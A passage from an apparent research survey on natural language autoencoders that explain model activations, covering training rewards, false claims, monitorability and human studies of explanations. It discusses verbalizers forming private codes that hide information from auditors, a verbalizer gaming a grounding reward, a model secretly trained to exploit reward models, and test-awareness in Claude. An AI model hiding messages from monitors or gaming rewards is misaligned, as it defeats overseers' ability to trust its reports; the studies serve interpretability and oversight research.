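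The second device is a KL penalty, which compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed the same recipe on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, and set the penalty weight to 0.01. *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, the public description of an autoencoder for another Qwen model, lists the same weight.

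A weight of 0.01 is a loose constraint. Both projects train the verbalizer with GRPO, which samples several explanations of one activation and compares their rewards. GRPO usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so an explanation one standard deviation better than the group's average gains 1 point. At a weight of 0.01, that offsets about 100 nats of divergence. Bazzani and Mossing allow 150 tokens, so the verbalizer could make every token almost twice as likely as the reference model does before the penalty cancelled the gain, which is far more divergence than a private code needs.

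Chalnev independently invented a very similar method. His *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* uses the original language model as the reference and gives it neither the activation nor the prompt, so it can only favour ordinary-looking text. A warm-started reference that is given the activation can also penalise fluent text on the wrong topic.

Neither Chalnev nor Bazzani and Mossing report training without the KL penalty or with a different weight on it. The garbled runs at Anthropic lacked the warm start, so they show its effect but don't isolate that of the KL penalty.

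How the reward is calculated also affects readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the logarithm of the reconstruction error because a few unusually long activations in one model, Gemma-3-27B, produced very large errors. This was no longer necessary once they rescaled every activation to the same length. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly and some test scores fell slightly, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same reconstruction quality (FVE).

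One possible reason is that a logarithmic reward depends on the proportional reduction in error. Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the reward as much as halving it from 0.8 to 0.4, although the second reduction is four times as large. Late in training, small gains in reconstruction can therefore outweigh the KL penalty. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would cancel some of this effect, so the explanation is tentative.

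### Writing and truth during training

Even with both devices, the Claude autoencoders' writing worsened steadily over training. The rate of verifiably false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat. The explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers, but some gains were small. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

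The false claims were usually related to the passage's topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation correctly identified the topic as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for recurring themes.

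They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy for individual passages. The reconstruction reward thus seems to put some pressure on the verbalizer to write true claims, but that pressure was too weak to reduce the rate of false ones.

### Does the reconstruction depend on specific claims?

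Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this pressure on a released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The audit took 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation alone. A claim $c$ counts as grounded if the change lowers the reconstruction score $\tilde{r}$ by more than a threshold τ:

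$$\tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

Here $z$ is the original explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited one. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated activation. Suppose an explanation scores 0.84 when it mentions "a race in Ohio" and 0.83 when it mentions "a race in Texas". With τ = 0.05, the location is ungrounded. The reconstructor hardly uses the location, so training does little to correct the verbalizer when it names the wrong state.

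The explanations averaged a score of 0.84, yet only 2.1% of their specific claims were grounded at τ = 0.05 (4.2% at τ = 0.02 and 1.6% at τ = 0.10). Paraphrasing an explanation preserved its score, but masking the content words destroyed it. The reconstruction therefore depended mostly on the general topic and little on particular facts.

These percentages are lower bounds because reconstruction can miss information that an activation encodes. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, reconstruction recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 to correct for these misses would still give less than 8%, although a correction based on topics may not apply to names and numbers.

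Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to an activation, and they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. Some of the false claims may therefore come from training the verbalizer on the warm-start texts. Claude wrote those texts with access to the passage, and its instructions suggested quoting examples. The verbalizer learns to write in the same detailed style but receives only one activation, so it has to guess the details that Claude could copy.

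Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a monitor could use an explanation to choose between rival accounts of an activation. The reconstructor served as the monitor. It had advantages that no person has, because it had trained with the verbalizer and the test compared its output with the real activation.

The reconstructor ranked the true account above accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account with one false claim, it ranked the true account higher only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points on a sample of 35, so this result is within two standard errors of the 50% expected from guessing, but it is also compatible with a success rate of about 70%.

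The design may understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's own explanation as true and edits it to make the false alternative. But verbalizers make many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right choice. Still, the result fits Dingeto's audit and probably has the same cause. The training objective compares a reconstruction with a single activation and never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false alternative.

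### Private codes

A private code is a false claim that the reconstruction depends on. This makes it more worrying than an ungrounded false claim, which is useless to the reconstructor. To find private codes, a researcher has to know what the activation contains, so Dingeto built a sandbox of synthetic stories and marketplace scenes by filling in fixed templates.

Codes appeared in all five standard runs. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. In one marketplace run, the code used a slot whose value the target model had not yet processed when it produced the activation. The verbalizer could not have been describing that slot, so its wording must have encoded something else for the reconstructor. Such a code could, for example, use "the cloth is red" to mean that the seller is a farmer.

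The sandbox verbalizers had begun with supervised training on correct descriptions. Starting from true text was not enough to prevent codes there.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the pair's explanations. Grounding in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. The new reconstructor could use the plain meaning of the text but had never learned the pair's convention. If it had simply been a worse reconstructor, grounding would have fallen for the true claims as well.

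Audits of larger models have found little sign of hidden codes in the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow over training. In Denamganaï's study, when an uninvolved model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's explanation.

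These tests can catch codes that depend on exact wording, punctuation or order. They would miss a code that relies on the false claim that the cloth is red, because the French translation, "le tissu est rouge", makes the same claim and could carry the same hidden message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried rewrites that removed contradictory claims or compressed the text to two or three sentences. FVE dropped substantially, which they attribute to lost information, but removing a code carried by the false claims would also lower FVE. Testing the explanations on an independently trained reconstructor would help distinguish the two possibilities.

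Dingeto's other result is some indirect evidence against codes in the Qwen autoencoder. If the reconstruction depends on very few individual claims, few of them can carry a code. But changing claims one at a time would not reveal a code spread over several. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably produce codes in their own models too eventually, though they have not seen this happen.

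### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction test itself, even when no code is present. Any text that gives the reconstructor enough information to identify the activation earns the same reward, whether or not the text correctly describes what that activation does in the model. The warm start and the KL penalty make the text fluent, which can make it look more trustworthy than the test justifies.

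In one of Chalnev's examples, a word problem has Alice giving apples to Bob, but the explanation at the word "She" describes Sarah giving away marbles. The explanation has the right event structure but the wrong name and objects. Yet when Chalnev rebuilt activations from the same system's explanations and looked for the nearest match among 1,000, it was the original 95.7% of the time.

A verbalizer can also identify an activation by quoting the passage. The quotation is true and readable, but an auditor who already has the passage learns nothing from it. Quoting works because the reconstructor is a modified copy of the target model, so it tends to reach a similar state when it reads the same words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each passage, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also trained a verbalizer that received 12 neighbouring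 activations at once. Its FVE was about 0.8, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

The main reply to Šekrst and Geld is a set of tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that use other kinds of evidence:

- **Editing an explanation.** Before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, explanations of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to their mouse equivalents, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time.
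- **Searching the training data.** An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.
- **Tracing the computation.** When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this account.
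- **Changing the situation.** The researchers measured how often explanations mentioned that the model was being tested. Such mentions were more common in tests than in real use. They also rose or fell when the researchers pushed the model's activations in the corresponding direction, and tended to become rarer when prompts were more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results connect the explanations to something in the model, but draw a weaker conclusion. The last test shows that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state might represent a belief about being tested, the format of a benchmark, or the artificial style of a prompt. Steering is similarly ambiguous. Editing the explanation to mention a mouse may influence the model much as a prompt about a mouse would, without proving that the original described a plan.

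Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an AI agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. The agent could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already encoded the secret, and it could have added this to the explanation instead of reading it from the activation.

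*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) largely removes this doubt for a simpler secret. The study used 12 models fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word, and verbalizers trained only on the original models. At positions where the text was identical and contained none of the three words, explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the verbalizers' weights could have produced this difference.

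Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a blogger's age, a book's historical period or a writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from the explanations. The explanations had therefore brought out information that was in the text but that Qwen3-8B could not readily report.

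The explanations still miss much of what an activation holds. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B simple sums with two-digit answers and took its activation just before the answer. A linear probe identified the first digit every time, but the explanations never gave the whole answer correctly and contained the right first digit in only 52% of cases. Probes also did better on all six classification tasks. On sentiment, the probe scored 88.5% and a judge reading the explanation scored 72.5%.

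Explanations are useful for generating hypotheses because they can suggest something that nobody thought to ask about, like the faulty Russian examples, whereas researchers have to choose a probe's question in advance. The evidence that individual sentences in an explanation are accurate is much weaker, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm findings by other methods before relying on them.

### Rewarding true claims

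Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a judge to the reward. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they trained for 50 more while Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the passage and with four continuations sampled from the target model. The judge gave a score $s$ from 1 to 9, and the reward became

$$r = -\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213$$

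In this formula, β weights the factuality reward, not the KL penalty. The best score adds 0.0213 and the worst subtracts the same amount. Bazzani and Mossing chose this value so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

The brief phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims that the judge could check. It lowered the score on detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but caused no meaningful decline on the other tests. Vagueness, which Claude also rated, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

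Rewarding true claims throughout training made false claims less common, but apparently because the explanations contained less information. One passage announced an event of Cornell University's Korean language programme. The ordinary verbalizer confidently but wrongly placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The verbalizer rewarded for true claims throughout training described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". This is closer to the truth but much less specific.

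The scoring rules for the brief phase gave almost no credit to statements that were true but empty. A verbalizer can still score higher by becoming vague, because the rules penalise false details heavily. If it would guess a university correctly one time in ten, leaving out the name is usually better, and also more honest when the activation doesn't contain the name. But an auditor looking for leads may prefer an uncertain detail to a vague statement that is likely to be true.

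The judge ignores claims it cannot check, including those about the model's inner state. Brief factuality training can therefore make descriptions of the passage more reliable, but it does not directly supervise claims about what the model intends or suspects. Readers who see the descriptions improve may wrongly place more trust in the claims about the model's inner state.

### More training can make an audit worse

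Better reconstruction does not always make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs, three for each of four versions of the method. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 steps, but over the remaining 400 steps the scores diverged:

| Test of the explanation | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Names a secret word the model has learned to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
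| Mentions a concept injected into the activation | Kept improving for most of training |
| Shows whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| Indicates the age group of a blog's author | Roughly flat |
| Mentions a plausible technique for solving a maths problem | Declined |
| Indicates the historical period of a book | Declined |

The reconstruction reward kept rising while the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps reconstruction more may displace information that helps it less. For example, a quotation from the problem could replace the mention of a mathematical technique. Someone who picks the version with the highest FVE may therefore get a worse auditing tool.

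They suspect the two scores stayed flat because the activations hold little more to report. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and a single activation may not contain that information.

### Training the target model

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement in grounding. The verbalizer had only merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

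Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the target model. During the target model's training, small linear classifiers have to predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the sandbox, verbalizers trained afterwards stated almost all the chosen facts correctly, and no private codes appeared. The target model's loss on predicting ordinary text rose by only 0.001 nats.

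RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model. Probes could read the chosen content reliably, but new verbalizers stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, and almost never without RECAP. The extra loss was about 0.010 nats, though the uncertainty range over three runs included zero.

RECAP also allows a check that does not depend on reconstruction. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations so that they contained lies but still reconstructed well. The edits removed about 87% of the drop in score that the lies would otherwise have caused. A probe on a RECAP-trained model still ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.95. A probe on an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.51, which is about chance. The check works only for facts that someone chose before training the model.

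## Studies with human readers

Researchers use human studies to test whether an explanation helps its reader, which reconstruction scores and automated judges can't show. They ask people which explanation they prefer, whether they can predict the model's output from it, or whether it leads them to better decisions, and the results can differ. For example, with the film-review classifier that relies on the film's title, readers would probably prefer a highlight on "dreadful", although it would mislead them about the classifier's other predictions.

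### Which highlights people prefer

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two convolutional text classifiers on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. Both networks gave each sentence a weight and classified the review from the weighted sum. One learned its weights from human highlights, while the other used ordinary attention and learned from the review labels alone. The network trained with highlights classified 90.0% of 200 test reviews correctly and the other 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

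Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw two copies of each review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. At least two workers had to agree on each of the 166 reviews. The workers preferred the supervised network's highlights for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20%, and judged them equal for 36%. Chance is unlikely to explain this margin, but all the highlights came from one pair of networks, each the best of several training runs.

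For one favourable review, the unsupervised network's top sentences described the plot, whereas the supervised network selected "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Zaidan and colleagues' annotators had marked opinions of this kind, so the supervised network had been trained on almost exactly what the workers were judging. The result is good evidence that supervision improves plausibility, but the workers had no way to judge fidelity.

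The participants also saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at the few reviews that both networks had misclassified, the supervised network's highlights tended to support the wrong label, while the unsupervised network's highlights more often supported the correct label. They consider the sample too small for a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, the highlights that people prefer would also make errors harder to notice.

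### Predicting the model's output

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines simulatability as how much better readers predict a model's output when they have the explanation as well as the input. If readers correctly predict 70% of outputs from the input alone and 80% with the explanation, simulatability is 10 percentage points. The paper contrasts this measure with counting the words an explanation shares with one written by a human.

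*UNIREX* (2021) presents a method for training models to extract highlights and tests it on short film reviews. Five annotators guessed the model's label from a highlighted review. In a separate task, they saw the label and rated how well the highlight matched it. The new method's highlights did better than those of the other methods in both tasks. Even with human highlights, the annotators' guesses were not close to 100% accurate, because people had marked reasons for the correct label and the model sometimes predicted the other one.

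A weakness of this test is that a reader who sees "dreadful" highlighted will guess "negative" without learning anything about how the classifier works. *ConSim* (2025), a test procedure for explanations, therefore gives explanations only before the reader has to predict outputs for new inputs. It presents them as a general account of the model, alongside learning examples, or both.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) avoided the problem by testing people on a different question from the one explained. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The researchers wrote or generated seven kinds of related question, for example by replacing a key term or adding background facts.

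Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The gain in accuracy was about 15 of 700 guesses, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, on questions with added facts, and fell slightly on one of the three sets written by language models. Confidence may have risen partly because the explanations always came in the second phase, but the increase was far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy.

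The participants' comments suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation named a programme that gives school lunches to eligible students, and a participant correctly used this criterion to predict the next answer. Another explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this inference as an example of a persuasive detail misleading someone.

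### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a language model to predict another model's outputs using explanations, and justifies this by citing earlier work in which prediction scores like these correlated with human ratings. It also provides explanations for the test inputs, which *ConSim* avoids because those explanations can give away the label.

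Withholding them does not solve every problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the *ConSim* experiments with more datasets, kinds of explanation and simulated readers. They balanced the test inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them, which meant that a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet a language model given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. It must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets without seeing any of its outputs.

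Adding explanations changed few of the simulated readers' predictions. In one task, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both led to an average score of 71.2%. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulated readers mostly solved the task without the explanations' help. Explanations made a clearer difference on harder tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

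*ConSim* replaces class names with labels such as "Class_1" to try to prevent this shortcut. Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that named the hidden class. The explanation contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for a weak simulated reader and 15 for a stronger one, but only 2 for people. The simulated readers answered a wider set of questions, and part of their gain may have come from attempting a guess more often. Even on the questions people also answered, a simulated reader agreed with people's yes/no guesses only about 60% of the time. Training a model to produce explanations that help such a reader could therefore yield text that does little to help people.

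### Making better decisions

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked crowdworkers to answer a question, then showed them a written explanation from GPT-3 or one of two smaller models and let them answer again. The workers tried to find the correct answer, not to predict the model's. An explanation counted as useful if the majority answer of five workers changed from wrong to right. It counted as not useful if the final answer was wrong, regardless of their first answer.

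On a set of general-knowledge questions, 18% of explanations were useful and 35% were not. For the remaining 47%, the workers were right both times. Useful explanations were sometimes false. One question asked whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s. The explanation dated the movement's start to the late 1600s but still led the workers to the correct answer, "yes".

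Joshi, Liu and colleagues also measured how similar each explanation was to the dataset's reference explanation. They used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words and so counts paraphrases as partly similar. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the association between similarity and usefulness was 0.04 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.06 on science questions. This is direct evidence against using similarity to a reference as a substitute for usefulness. However, the reference explanations themselves improved workers' accuracy on new, related questions more than any model's explanations did. An explanation that resembles a good one overall may not help if the one fact a reader needs is missing or wrong.

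They then rewarded one of the smaller models for explanations that helped a language model answer related questions. The share of useful explanations rose from 15% to 17% and the share of unhelpful ones fell from 44% to 40%, while the rewarded model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on real human decisions. Visitors to a research website read short social-media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Each post came with hints that never gave a verdict, such as "Look for em dashes". Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from three commercial language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

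The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator, a set of five small networks that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" given a post and its hints. It predicted 71.0% of held-out decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the posts, so the hints affected its predictions. Shu and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy at 72.9%, the score for always predicting the majority response to each combination of post and hints. This ceiling is a poor benchmark because most combinations had only about four responses, and with four responses each, that method would appear 69% accurate even if everyone guessed at random.

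If $q$ is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader decides correctly, the reward is

$$r = \max(1 + \log q,\ -5)$$

The explainer, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, was trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - 0.04\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - 0.001\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length in tokens}]$$

Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.31 to 0.78, while $q = 0.1$ gives −1.30. The reference model $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting version of Qwen, so the KL penalty keeps the explainer's writing close to that model's output, not to human explanations. The penalty is also weak, because Shu and colleagues trained with GRPO, as the activation-explainer projects did, and hints one standard deviation better than average can therefore offset about 25 nats of divergence. The prompt, which required two to six lines beginning "Look for", may have done more than the penalty to keep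 the text readable.

For the final test, Shu and colleagues replaced the simulator with 693 human participants. They randomly assigned each participant to receive hints from one of four explainers and collected 7,455 decisions on new posts. The table gives the share of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between posts and participants.

| What the explainer learned from | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
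|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of human decisions | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Simulator of a language model's decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accuracy of its own verdict | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

The second row gives another reason for caution about simulated readers. A language model playing the participant identified 76.4% of posts correctly, so its decisions could not show which hints people needed. The results in the last row suggest that preferred explanations may not improve decisions, although those preferences came from a model.

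No group saw posts without hints or with hints from the untrained Qwen, so the experiment can't show how much the hints helped compared with either. Shu and colleagues also didn't train a model without the KL penalty, so the penalty's effect on readers is unknown.

It is also unclear whether readers learned to recognise AI writing or followed hints that implied an answer. A hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while one about informal language suggests a person. In the original data, readers identified 65.3% of AI posts correctly when the hints suggested AI and 37.3% when they suggested a person. The explainer is never given the correct label, so it must classify the post correctly for its hints to suggest the right author. If it misclassifies the post, persuasive hints will lead readers to the wrong answer.

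### When the model is wrong

The main objection to human-like explanations is that they can make wrong answers convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. Ratings rose when a language model argued for an answer and fell when it argued against one, even though people need no expert help with common sense.

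Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how written explanations affected the decisions of 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the overall increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The extreme style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

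Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with 308 people and difficult factual questions. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
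| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants rated the justification almost equally good for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, so they could not tell from the explanations alone which answers to trust. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation.

Explanations still raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones (11 points compared with 4.6). By these figures, explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time. But Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with the wrong answers was already high and had little room to rise. Explanations could increase it more on ordinary questions.

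The reply to the objection is that people can't check an explanation they can't read. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, judges got worse at spotting wrong solutions as the mathematics became harder to understand. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which a reader can see is only about half. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may be partly due to those particular questions.

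The reply works only if readers can see errors and look for them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced blind acceptance only when they made checking an answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A penalty that makes explanations sound more human could remove contradictions without correcting the answers, leaving readers fewer signs that an answer is wrong. Links to sources give readers another way to check, and they reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation, but participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.
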